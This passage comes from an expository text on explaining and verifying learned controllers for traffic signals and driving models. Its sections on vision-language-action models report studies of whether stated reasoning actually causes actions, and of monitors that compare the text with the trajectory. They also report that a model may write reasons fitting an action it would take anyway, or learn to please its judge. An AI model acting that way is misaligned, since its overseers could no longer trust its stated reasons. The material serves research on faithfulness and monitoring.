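Kim and colleagues scored FAX with the same test, in which a language model reads an explanation and predicts what the policy will do in changed states. They asked 41 questions about three policies, one trained to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. With FAX, 46 per cent of the predictions were correct. The best alternative, a dashboard showing the output of several explanation tools, reached 20 per cent. A version in which the language model reflected on its draft explanation and revised it without testing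 any claims scored 18 per cent, about the same as the 17 per cent for unrevised drafts, so the gain came from running the policy, not from revising the draft.

The comparison somewhat favours FAX, because the method tests claims with the same kind of state edit that the scoring uses. The tests are also easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims than for one that covers more of the policy's behaviour. More than half of the predictions still failed. No people took part, so it is unknown whether engineers would predict the policy better after reading these explanations.

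A high score can also come from general knowledge. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on classifiers for diabetes, credit and reoffending, where guessing would score 0.5. A language model without explanation tools scored 0.74, and FAX scored 0.70. The plain model could often guess what a sensible classifier would do. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important input, the plain model's score fell while FAX's held steady.

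The same mistake is possible with traffic controllers, because a language model knows that long queues usually get green and could predict many of a good controller's choices without learning anything about that controller. A fair test would include controllers that behave unusually, such as one that ignores queues and switches to east–west as soon as the minimum green has passed.

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, test a written explanation by turning it into executable rules. A user might ask, "When do you give green to east–west traffic?" A language model converts the question into a search of recorded states and actions. A separate program replaces the numbers with levels such as "low" and "high", groups similar states, and finds conditions that the frequent states in each group share. A fixed template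 then produces a sentence such as "The eastern queue is high and the northern queue is low." The researchers also tried using language models to write this sentence, but the models omitted some of the data.

Terra and colleagues count the rules' conditions, the conditions that appear under more than one action, and the recorded states that no condition covers. They also measure how closely the rules match the policy and how well they perform when used as the controller.

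Turning a sentence into a rule requires information that the sentence lacks, such as how to weight each action. Suppose "the eastern queue is high" describes 60 records in which the controller chose east–west and 40 in which it chose north–south. One weighting that Terra and colleagues consider divides each count by the number of records that meet the condition. The weights are then 0.6 and 0.4, and the rule predicts east–west. Another divides each count by the number of times the controller chose that action overall. If it chose east–west 600 times and north–south 100 times, the weights are 0.1 and 0.4, and the rule predicts north–south. The method also assigns states that no condition covers to the nearest condition. Its fidelity score therefore applies to the text together with the weights and this fallback rule, and someone who reads only the text may predict the policy less well.

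### Controllers that write before they act

Traffic-R1, the language model that its developers say runs signals for real drivers, writes out its reasoning about a junction and then names a phase. Similar models for driving, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and produce both text and a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Much of the research on their reasoning concerns Alpamayo, a family of open models from NVIDIA. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter model released in March 2026. It writes a short statement such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red" and then plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. A successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, followed in August.

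Alpamayo first learns, through supervised fine-tuning, to copy recorded drives and the reasons written for them. During reinforcement learning, it then produces several responses to the same scene, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. According to *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), the reward has three parts, which cover the quality of the reasoning, the agreement between reasoning and trajectory, and the trajectory itself, including collisions, jerky motion and distance from the recorded drive.

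The versions were trained differently, which matters for the experiments. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) report that the Alpamayo-R1 model they tested had only supervised fine-tuning, while Alpamayo 1.5 also had reinforcement learning.

NVIDIA has reported road tests of Alpamayo-R1 in city traffic. But the studies discussed here all used recorded drives or simulations, and none describes an Alpamayo model in regular service.

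### When a stated reason is a cause

A driving model can produce matching text and actions in more than one way. Two simple diagrams show the difference, with arrows pointing from causes to effects:

- Chain: camera images → text → trajectory
- Fork: text ← camera images → trajectory

Suppose the cameras show a red light, and the model writes that the light is red and brakes. In the chain, the text causes the braking, while in the fork, the red light causes the text and the braking separately. An observer sees the same sentence and the same braking in both cases. To tell them apart, a tester has to keep the images fixed and change the text to "the light is green". The car should then drive on if the chain is correct, but still brake if the fork is correct.

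Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers by researchers at NVIDIA, warn that a text can look like reasoning even though a separate planner produced the action. In Alpamayo, the component that computes the trajectory has access to both the scene and the text, so the trajectory can depend partly on the text and partly on the scene directly.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, turn this distinction into definitions. A model is mechanistically faithful if its action depends on the text and the observation has no other route to the action. For a text with a single step, this means

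p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

Here o is the observation, z the text the model would have written, z′ the text a tester puts in its place, and a the action. The "do" marks a deliberate change. The right-hand side omits o because the images should make no further difference once the text is fixed. If the tester overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right.

No good driving model could meet this definition in full. The words "turn right" don't specify the position of the kerb, so the model still needs its cameras to turn safely. A more practical standard would require the text to determine which manoeuvre the car makes, while the images supply the details of the path.

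Testing mechanistic faithfulness requires interventions, which are hard to build into training. Foutter and colleagues therefore also define behavioural consistency, which a judge can assess from the model's ordinary output. Their model writes a scene description, a justification and a named manoeuvre before it produces a trajectory. The judge checks five pairs:

- the camera images and the scene description
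- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the trajectory
- the justification and the trajectory.

A response counts as consistent only if all five pairs fit. Foutter and colleagues prove that, given a perfect judge, consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness, since steps should fit together if each really produces the next. Consistency is not sufficient, because the fork can also produce five matching pairs.

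The proof assumes that anything a faithful model derives from a step also follows from that step's meaning. But a real model might misread a green light, write that it is red, and brake because of that sentence. A text can therefore fail the check against the images because it is wrong about the road, even though it correctly identifies what made the car brake.

### What reinforcement learning does to the reasons

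A model's driving can improve without its stated reasons improving. Foutter and colleagues used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator looked at the scene and the reasons each version gave, and judged whether the reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's trajectory was closer to the recorded drive.

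Steering improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the text from the version trained with reinforcement learning, but trajectories often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse. Foutter and colleagues call the link between text and trajectory inconclusive. Even a stronger correlation would not have shown that one depends on the other, since training can improve them separately.

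They then trained their own planner on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. All versions started from the same supervised model and differed in their reinforcement-learning reward. One reward measured only how close the trajectory was to the recorded drive. Another added a score from Pinocchio, a smaller model they had trained to detect mismatches among the five pairs. Google's Gemini model judged the results, shown here as percentages of responses.

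| Training | All five pairs consistent | Justification fits manoeuvre | Justification fits trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7 | 95.1 | 43.2 |
| With the trajectory reward | 43.4 | 95.5 | 59.1 |
| With the consistency reward added | 61.4 | 97.3 | 71.1 |

Even before reinforcement learning, the justification fitted the named manoeuvre in about 95 per cent of responses. It fitted the scene description in only 68.5 per cent, and the trajectory in fewer than half. A reader who compared the justification only with the manoeuvre would not notice how often it failed to fit the trajectory.

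Adding the consistency reward made the planner slightly less accurate, increasing its average distance from the recorded drive by about 4 per cent compared with the trajectory reward alone. The rise in consistency is harder to interpret, because Pinocchio was trained on Gemini's labels and Gemini also did the final scoring. The planner may have learned partly to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. However, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the pair.

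Foutter and colleagues also tried a reward based on swapping reasons between examples, which is closer to the idea of mechanistic faithfulness. The planner trained this way was consistent in 43.9 per cent of responses, hardly more than with the trajectory reward alone. None of these percentages measures how often the text caused the action, because the final tests did not edit any text.

In a last experiment, they took 66 German scenes and used an image generator to insert hazards such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a falling cyclist. The planner trained for consistency did best. Its reasons were appropriate to the hazard in 18.2 per cent of cases and its trajectory in 31.8 per cent, but both were appropriate and connected to each other in only 7.6 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5.

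The experiment used 66 scenes, so 7.6 per cent is five responses and 4.6 per cent is about three. If the planner's reasons and trajectories had responded to hazards independently of each other, both would have been right in about four scenes by chance. The experiment is too small to show that the reasons helped the planner avoid hazards, but it does show that trajectories often reacted to a hazard without a matching reason. None of the models was trained on artificial images, which may have lowered all the scores.

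### Putting false reasons into the model

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 changed the text and observed the trajectory. *CausalDriveBench* consists mainly of 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes, and also has 1,000 reference trajectories for altered scenes. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation between answering the questions correctly and predicting the recorded trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5 was among the best at predicting trajectories but answered only 36.9 per cent of the questions correctly, below the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason, the general model it was built from, scored 70.6 per cent. Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding agreement between reasoning and trajectory caused much of this drop, because it ties the reasoning to typical driving. This remains a guess, because they compared only three training recipes and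 did not retrain a model without that reward.

To test whether reasoning drives the trajectory, researchers used a scene in which a car accelerates through a green light. They replaced each model's text, in turn, with five incompatible alternatives: caution because of a pedestrian, an emergency stop at a red light, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the text determined the manoeuvre, the five paths should have diverged. For Alpamayo 1.5 and another driving model, OpenREAD, they almost overlapped.

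The researchers then hid the camera images and the record of the car's recent motion. With the images hidden, OpenREAD's paths began to spread apart, so its text could affect the path when better information was missing. Alpamayo's paths stayed together even with both inputs hidden. Chembu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo's trajectory component never reads the text. The replacement text may instead have failed to reach that component as the model's own text would have. The experiment can't rule this out because no condition produced an effect in Alpamayo. It also covers only one scene.

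Manalu and colleagues used many more scenes and tighter controls. They tested four driving models on 799 scenes from one dataset, 349 driving events from another, or both. They kept the images fixed and edited the text in five ways:

- deleting it
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
- inserting a decision from another scene
- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right"
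- negating the decision with a fixed template.

Any change of wording might affect a model slightly, so the researchers also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average effect of each edit as a percentage of this distance. AutoVLA's results are from the dataset of 349 events.

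| Model | Deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

AutoVLA and ORION needed some text to drive normally, but its content mattered less than its presence. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text, by contrast, had almost no effect, while each of the three changes to its meaning moved the trajectory. A rewritten decision shifted the end of the path about two metres more than a paraphrase did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane.

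The two studies therefore disagree about Alpamayo 1.5.

| | Chembu and colleagues | Manalu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 | 1 | 349 |
| Control for wording | None | Paraphrase with the same meaning |
| Measurement | Visual comparison of plotted paths | Distance between paths |
| Effect of false reasons | None visible | 14 to 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras |

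The larger study deserves more weight, and a third study supports its finding. In VLADriveBench, Yu and colleagues edited models' reasoning in a driving simulator and found that Alpamayo 1.5's text affects its actions, while ORION's does not. So Alpamayo 1.5 seems to be a mixture of chain and fork, with the cameras influencing its actions much more than the text does.

A weak response to false reasons can be appropriate. If the text calls for an emergency stop at a red light but the cameras show green, a safe model should give the cameras some weight. But a model that can act against its text in this way can also act for reasons missing from the text.

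### Text that matches without being the cause

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited texts with the trajectories that followed. In 187 of 202 scenes from the larger dataset, AutoVLA's path ended on the side named in its text. But in the same dataset, replacing the text's decision with one from another scene moved the path less than 1 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. The text and trajectory thus agree very well although the text has little influence on the trajectory, roughly as they would if both had a common cause. One possibility is the driving instruction the model receives with the images, which could determine the direction in both.

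Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side named in its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. This seems to contradict its clear response to edited text. The discrepancy may partly arise because Manalu and colleagues measured direction by the side on which the path ended, which can mislead on a bend. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which Alpamayo 1.5 planned to nudge left around a rubbish bin. The road curved right, so the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading, even though the car had moved left within its lane, as its text had indicated. Many of Alpamayo's sideways movements are similarly small, so a curve can easily hide them.

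In a further experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the images instead of the text. They removed the object a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new texts no longer mentioned the missing object, which suggests the reasons depend on what the cameras show. But the trajectory did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same. The researchers inspected these cases by eye and don't report how many there were.

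None of these studies tested a signal controller. Traffic-R1 would be easier to test than a car, because it chooses among a few phases and changes in its choice are easy to count. Engineers could save several hundred of its decisions, keep the traffic data fixed, and replace "the eastern queue is the longest" with "the northern queue is the longest" in its reasoning. They would also need the paraphrases and deletions that Manalu and colleagues used. If the phase almost never changed, the operator should not treat the stated reason as the cause of the green light.

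### Checking the text against the path while driving

A program can check whether a trajectory carries out the manoeuvre described in a text, even if the cause of the trajectory is unknown. Yu and colleagues built monitors that do this and tested them on 150 pairs of text and trajectory that Alpamayo 1.5 had produced in a simulator built from real drives. Before comparing the texts with the trajectories, they assessed the texts by hand. They counted a text as reliable if it fitted the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave reasons that made sense.

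A third of the texts failed, mostly because they did not fit the scene. One gave a vehicle ahead in the same lane as the reason for keeping a distance, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Texts about following another car were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, while texts about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. The pairs were chosen for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving.

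Among the 100 reliable texts, people judged that 26 did not match the trajectory. The researchers then compared three kinds of monitor:

- The rule-based monitor translates both text and path into a fixed list of manoeuvres and compares the results.
- The ego-frame monitor gives the text and the path's coordinates, measured from the car, to another AI model, which scores how well they match.
- The lane-aware monitor also gives that model the path's position relative to the lane, so that following a bend doesn't look like a turn.

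The rule-based monitor caught 9 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 matching pairs. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the ego-frame monitor caught 18 and wrongly flagged 15. The lane-aware monitor caught 21 and wrongly flagged 4. Lane information mattered more than the choice of judge, since a small 4-billion-parameter model did better with it than Opus 5.5 did without it.

Speed is a problem because the car makes a new plan every tenth of a second. One of the large models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds per check, long enough for the car to make more than 30 further plans. The fastest judge, Jev 1.14, needed about a tenth of a second but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. In a test with the small model, raising an alarm only after two mismatches in a row increased the share of alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 per cent, but reduced the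 share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 per cent.

A mismatch is a useful warning, since 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. With Opus 5.5, the lane-aware monitor flagged all 7 but also raised 18 alarms on the 91 safe trajectories. These were offline tests on recorded output, so they don't show whether a car that reacted to the alarms would drive more safely.

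A match between text and trajectory is much weaker evidence of safety. If a model describes a car that isn't there and slows down for it, the two still agree. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, 5 carried out exactly the manoeuvre in the text, so even a perfect monitor of this kind would have passed them. The monitors also depend on reliable text, which people had to select by hand. Of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the original 150 pairs, 8 came with unreliable text and were left out of the monitors' test.

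A match between an explanation and an action does not show that the text caused the action. AutoVLA would pass a check of direction in more than nine scenes out of ten, although its stated decisions have little effect on its path. Training can make this worse. The reward for Alpamayo already includes agreement between reasoning and trajectory. A model can earn that reward by acting on its reasons or by writing reasons that fit a path it would have taken anyway, and a monitor would give both models the same score.

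## Replacing the network with a controller people can read

If engineers can read the formula or short program that runs the signals, it is both the policy and its explanation, so nobody has to test whether the two match. Researchers have trained readable controllers directly and extracted them from trained networks. A third method converts a network into a decision tree that makes exactly the same choices.

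### Scoring formulas and short programs

An early readable controller, first released in 2019, comes from Ault, Hanna and Sharon's *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (2020). It gives every phase a score and picks the phase with the highest one:

g(s, Φ) = Σ_φ Σᵢ (wᵢsᵢ)^pᵢ × Σⱼ (w′ⱼfⱼ)^p′ⱼ

Φ is a phase and φ is one of its two movements. Each movement has six readings s: stopped vehicles, approaching vehicles, total and average stopped time, average queue per lane, and the average speed of approaching vehicles. The four flags f show what kind of clearance interval, if any, a change to this phase would need. Training adjusts the weights and exponents, which total 352 for an 11-phase junction in Murray, Utah.

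Ault and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simpler formula that has one weight per reading. The westbound phase scores 22.53 and the eastbound phase 19.31, so westbound traffic keeps its green although eastbound cars are queuing to turn left. The speed of cars approaching in the left-turn lane contributes 11.04 of the westbound score. If those cars were moving half as fast, the westbound score would drop to 17.01 and the light would change. This prediction follows from the controller's formula, whereas one based on an attribution for a network would need an experiment to support it.

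They also prove that the full formula is monotonic. If raising one reading while the others stay the same increases a phase's score in one state, it never decreases that score in another. This guarantee is limited because readings rarely change one at a time. A car that joins a queue raises the number of stopped vehicles but lowers their average stopped time, so the phase's score could fall even if it increases with each reading.

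Ault and colleagues tested the controller in SUMO with recorded demand from three days in 2019. Training the formula by ordinary Q-learning failed even in light traffic. They therefore let the formula run the signals while they trained a network alongside it, and repeatedly adjusted the formula to copy the network's choice of phase. The best version cut delay by up to 19.4 per cent compared with actuated signals, the common type that responds to detectors by fixed rules, but a deep Q-network did better. Standard polynomials could not clear the traffic by the end of the day.

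The readable controller lost performance mostly because good settings were hard to find, rather than because of the formula's shape. When a slower search tuned the same 352 numbers, delay fell by up to 30 per cent, which was competitive with the network. But that search needed about 4,000 simulated days to settle, and some of the settings it tried were terrible.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *π-Light*, search for a short program instead. The program computes a priority v for each pair of entry and exit lanes, and the controller picks the phase whose pairs have the highest total. A program might read:

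v = waiting cars on the entry lane
if there are more than 12 cars on the exit lane, subtract twice that number from v

The language allows only vehicle counts, constants, addition, subtraction and if-then-else. A sequence can have at most six elements, and conditions can be nested at most two deep. Gu and colleagues left out products of two counts because those are harder to interpret. The search builds programs one change at a time, runs each in a simulator and explores more of the branches that have produced the shortest travel times.

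The table gives the average travel times in seconds that Gu and colleagues measured on six simulated road networks, with the hand-written rule MaxPressure for comparison.

| Road network | MaxPressure | Best neural controller | π-Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou 1 | 121.2 | 102.9 | 90.5 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 138.7 | 121.0 | 118.6 |
| Atlanta | 261.0 | 248.5 | 231.2 |
| Jinan | 340.1 | 295.2 | 275.1 |
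| Los Angeles | 588.2 | 489.9 | 437.4 |
| Manhattan | 315.8 | 195.6 | 204.3 |

### Where performance stands

Later formulas have overtaken the neural controller in Manhattan too. Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *GPLight+*, evolve formulas by genetic programming, which alters and recombines promising candidates. The same researchers' *SymLight* (2025) uses a tree search like π-Light's but does allow products. It had the lowest average travel time on all six networks, including 410 seconds in Los Angeles. One formula it found for a single junction in Hangzhou is

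priority = L × D²

where L measures how full the entry lane is, and D is the number of cars near the stop line in that lane as a share of all cars at the junction.

Such formulas can also transfer to a new city better than networks do. Liao and colleagues took controllers trained at one junction in Hangzhou and ran them in Atlanta without retraining. SymLight's formulas averaged 240 seconds, compared with 328 for MPLight, a neural controller, and 261 for MaxPressure, which needs no training.

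These comparisons don't show that readable controllers are better in general. The networks learned from local rewards, such as the pressure at their own junction, while the searches for π-Light and SymLight optimised average travel time directly, so some of the gain may come from that difference in objective. The neural controllers also date from 2019 to 2022, and all the results come from simulation.

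In 2026, Xie and colleagues reported that formulas fitted separately to each road and traffic pattern shortened travel time by about 12 per cent on average compared with two of the networks they imitated, CoLight and FRAP. Their travel times were roughly equal to MPLight's but 8 per cent longer than TinyLight's. The formulas modelled on FRAP need about 80 arithmetic operations per decision, compared with FRAP's 184,000. *SignalClaw* (2026), in which a language model writes readable control rules, names planning ahead as a remaining advantage of reinforcement learning. Planning ahead might mean clearing one queue now to stop another from blocking a junction in 30 seconds.

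Xie and colleagues also measured what happens when the search has different goals, using 175 combinations of network, road layout and traffic.

| Goal of the search | Agreement with the network | Change in travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 68% | 14% longer |
| Both | 64% | 8% shorter |
| Travel time only | 55% | 13% shorter |

The formulas that performed best matched their networks in little more than half of the recorded states. A city that replaced a network with one of them would be installing a different controller and would have to repeat any tests the network had passed.

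### Extracting a tree that takes over

Decision trees are another readable form. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe VIPER, the extraction method mentioned earlier, as a loop:

1. Run the current tree and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network runs instead.
2. Ask the network which action it would take in each of these states.
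3. Add the answers to those from earlier rounds, and draw a sample in which costly states appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample and start again.

At the end, the program keeps the tree that performed best. The weight of a state in the third step is

ℓ(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the difference between the return the network expects and the return after the worst possible action. Suppose that the network expects a return of −40 at a junction. If the worst phase would lower this to −42, the state has a weight of 2. If the worst phase would block the next junction and lower it to −90, the weight is 50, and the state appears 25 times as often in the sample. The tree then uses more of its splits on moments when a mistake matters.

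Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with an artificial problem in which counting how often a policy agrees with the network is misleading. A policy that differs from the network only in the one state that determines the reward gets none, while a policy that differs almost everywhere gets nearly the maximum. In the video game Pong, a tree trained with the weighting needed 769 nodes to play perfectly, and one trained without it needed 7,967.

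| Task | Nodes in tree | Score of tree and network | What the researchers proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 | 21 and 21 | How far five sampled states can shift before the action might change |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 and 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 and 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps, under simplified physics |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 and 4,189 | Nothing |

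In simplified Pong, the tree had played perfectly in tests, but the proof program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The extraction had introduced this mistake, since the original network did not make it. Bastani and colleagues found the part of the tree responsible, added one node that chose a safer action there, and ran the program again. It proved in less than five seconds that no such position remained.

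A proof may require a different teacher. They also tried to prove that a cart-pole controller always returns the pole to its upright position. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it had this property, because training had only rewarded keeping the pole from falling. So they extracted a new tree from a classical controller designed for stability and proved, using a close approximation of the physics, that this tree returns the pole to upright from any sufficiently small disturbance.

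Carmakers have a practical reason to extract a readable controller. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) point out that ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in cars, does not account for machine learning. They trained a network to shift gears, fitted trees of increasing size to it, and turned the trees into look-up tables, which control engineers already know how to test. Some trees beat the benchmark shifting rules and were still small enough to produce a manageable table. Learning a table directly had worked badly, partly because every entry needed its own training data. As with Ault and colleagues' formula, the network was useful for training a readable controller, even though it would never run the vehicle itself.

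### Converting a network exactly

An extracted tree can make mistakes that the network doesn't. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid this by computing the tree from the network's weights instead of from examples. Their method works for a common type of network, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Once we know which neurons are above zero, the network reduces to a set of weighted sums of its inputs. The tree therefore tests whether each neuron is above zero, one after another, and then which action has the highest score.

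In Chang and colleagues' smallest example, a single neuron outputs its input x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The scores of the three actions are 0.001, 0 and the neuron's output. When x is 0 or less, action 1 has the highest score. When x is positive, action 3 has the highest score only if x exceeds 0.001. The tree needs only two questions and three leaves. Chang and colleagues prove that a tree built this way selects the same action as the network for every possible input, so its fidelity is 1 on any set of states.

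They tested the method on mountain car, with two inputs, and cart-pole, with four. Every conversion took less than a minute. The tree makes the same choices as the network, so performance could not change, but proofs about the controller ran up to 21 times faster for mountain car and twice as fast for cart-pole. Proofs that covered a whole run at once still soon became too slow as runs got longer. For mountain car, proofs about a network with a single hidden neuron exceeded the 60,000-second limit on runs longer than 38 steps, and proofs about its three-leaf tree exceeded it on runs longer than 64 steps. Longer runs required a method that advances a step or so at a time and overestimates where the system could be.

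The tree can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Doubling the width of both layers in a network with two hidden layers multiplies Chang and colleagues' upper bound on the tree's size by about 1,000 with five inputs, as on Interstate 24, and by about 4 trillion with the 21 inputs of Gozlan and Goldman's junction. Real trees may be far smaller than the bound, but some signal controllers may still not convert.

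These trees are also hard to read, because their questions compare a weighted sum of all the inputs with zero. An engineer learns much less from such a question than from "are more than ten cars waiting in the east?" Chang and colleagues use the tree for proofs and leave the network in control. They don't propose that anyone read the tree or run it on a device.

### How much of the gap this closes

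If people can follow a readable controller, a full check no longer needs the first of its three comparisons, the one between the explanation and the policy. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) shows how much readability depends on the controller's form. The researchers started with a cruise controller computed by another program, a table of 300,000 lines that keeps a car from hitting the one in front. A standard decision tree for the table had 987 nodes, which they considered too large to explain. Another tree had only three nodes and was safe, but it slowed the car to its minimum speed. When they let the tree's tests use the equations of motion, a tree with 11 nodes kept the full performance. This tree was clear enough to reveal a bug in the model of the cars.

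So a controller doesn't always have to perform worse to be readable, but someone may have to supply the right concepts. On half-cheetah, however, even a tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4 per cent below the network, and no one could follow a tree of that size as a whole. An engineer could still trace any single decision from the top of the tree to a leaf, which isn't possible with a network.

A short rule is also only as clear as its inputs. VIPER's tree for Pong used the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, although its teacher worked from pixels. A tree over the teacher's internal features would have been no easier to interpret than the network. At a junction, the inputs usually have familiar names, but the "queue" may be a constant used where a detector is missing, as in Chattanooga. Some controllers described as interpretable are still networks. *A Structurally Interpretable Hybrid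 Multi-Head TD3 Framework* describes a network divided into parts for different behaviours, such as clearing queues, and shows how much weight each part gets. It does not claim that these weights give a causal explanation.

A readable policy can still be bad. If a network ignores queues and switches to east–west whenever the minimum green has passed, an exactly equivalent decision tree will do the same. The usual reply is that the fault is easier to find in the tree, because an engineer can audit its rules line by line.

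Reading SymLight's formula for Hangzhou, L × D², reveals two problems that someone would have had to think of testing for in a network. The formula contains no reading from the exit lanes, so the controller would keep sending cars towards a road that was already full. It also has no term that increases while a driver waits. If all the cars in each lane are near the stop line and the lanes have the same capacity, the priority grows with the cube of the number of cars, so a lane with five cars scores 125 times as much as a lane with one. A single car on a side street could wait for as long as the main road stayed busy. SymLight's eight inputs include counts of waiting cars but not how long they have waited, so none of its formulas could prevent such a wait.

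It is easier, though, to read what a controller does in a given state than to work out what happens after a hundred such decisions. The tree for simplified Pong had only 31 nodes, but it took a proof program to find the starting position from which it could lose. The audit must also cover the version that runs. Xie and colleagues automatically check each candidate formula for sensible behaviour, for instance that more traffic doesn't lower a phase's score, but they add a fixed bonus or penalty for each phase only after this check. In the Hangzhou rule described earlier, two phases have a bonus of 0.42 and another has a penalty of 0.34. Someone who read only the checked formula would not know that it must favour the penalised phase by more than 0.76 before that phase can beat either of the two with a bonus.

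Masks and guards remain outside the readable policy too. If a tree replaced the network on Interstate 24 and chose 30 mph, the speed-matching guard could still change the sign to 40. The yellow lights in Ault and colleagues' simulation likewise come from rules outside the formula. An engineer worried about the driver on the side street might add a guard that forces a green after two minutes of red. The explanation "this phase had the highest priority" would then be wrong for every green the guard forced.

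This problem is easier to fix in a readable controller than in a network. On Interstate 24, engineers could write the guards and a short rule as one program, with the legal maximum and the operator's settings as inputs. They could then audit and test the whole program that determines the sign. The program would still depend on the detectors, and nobody could tell from reading it how drivers would respond.

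## Proving properties of the network itself

A city might keep a neural network because no readable controller performs as well. Engineers can still prove specific facts about the network, much as researchers proved facts about extracted trees. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines a property as a set of inputs and a condition on the output. A proof shows that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, and a counterexample is an input in the set for which it doesn't.

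### From an explanation to a provable claim

An explanation of the Interstate 24 policy might be "It lowers the limit when traffic ahead is slow." Nobody can prove or refute this without defining "slow" and "lowers". One precise version is "For every speed under 30 mph and every occupancy in range, the output is at most 40."

The claim must also cover the network's three other inputs. The strictest version allows any upstream speed and occupancy and any of the five downstream limits. A program called a verifier looks for an input within these ranges for which the network ranks 50, 60 or 70 highest. If it proves that none exists, the claim holds for every such reading, including combinations nobody has tested. If it finds one, perhaps at 28 mph with a downstream limit of 70, the claim is false and the engineers have an exact state to investigate.

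A counterexample may be a state that ordinary traffic never produces, such as a speed of 5 mph with an occupancy of zero. Engineers can exclude such combinations from the input set, but the proof then doesn't cover a broken detector that reports them. They could instead prove the strict claim for consistent readings and a looser one for all readings.

Tests at selected inputs give weaker evidence than proofs. For instance, Xie and colleagues automatically check their formulas by multiplying one demand input by several factors while holding the other inputs fixed. A formula that passes could still behave wrongly at a factor between those tested, whereas a proof would cover every value in the range.

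Attributions can also become provable claims. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of inputs that guarantees the decision when they keep their current values, however the other inputs vary within a stated range. To find one for a speed limit, engineers start with all five inputs fixed. They free one and use the verifier to check whether the decision can now change. If it can, they fix that input again; otherwise, they leave it free. They then repeat the check for the next input. After five rounds, they might be able to state that with a speed of 24 mph and a downstream limit of 30, the network picks 30 whatever the other three readings are within that range.

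This statement depends on the range allowed for the free inputs but, unlike a SHAP score, not on a background set. Several answers can also be correct. For the policy that uses the higher of two detector readings, either detector is sufficient by itself when both show the maximum, and the order of the rounds determines which one the engineer sees.

### Bounding an output by hand

A verifier has to check whole ranges of inputs, such as all speeds between 0 and 30 mph, because it can't test every value separately. Bound propagation does this by computing, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output.

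A network with a single neuron is enough to show the method. Let q be the eastern queue and w the northern queue, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The neuron computes

h = max(0, q − w)

and the output is

y = h − 0.5h + 0.1.

The controller gives green to east–west traffic if y is positive. The engineers claim that it always does so when q is between 0.6 and 0.8 and w is between 0.3 and 0.7. Simple intervals give these ranges:

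- q − w is between 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5
- h is between 0 and 0.5
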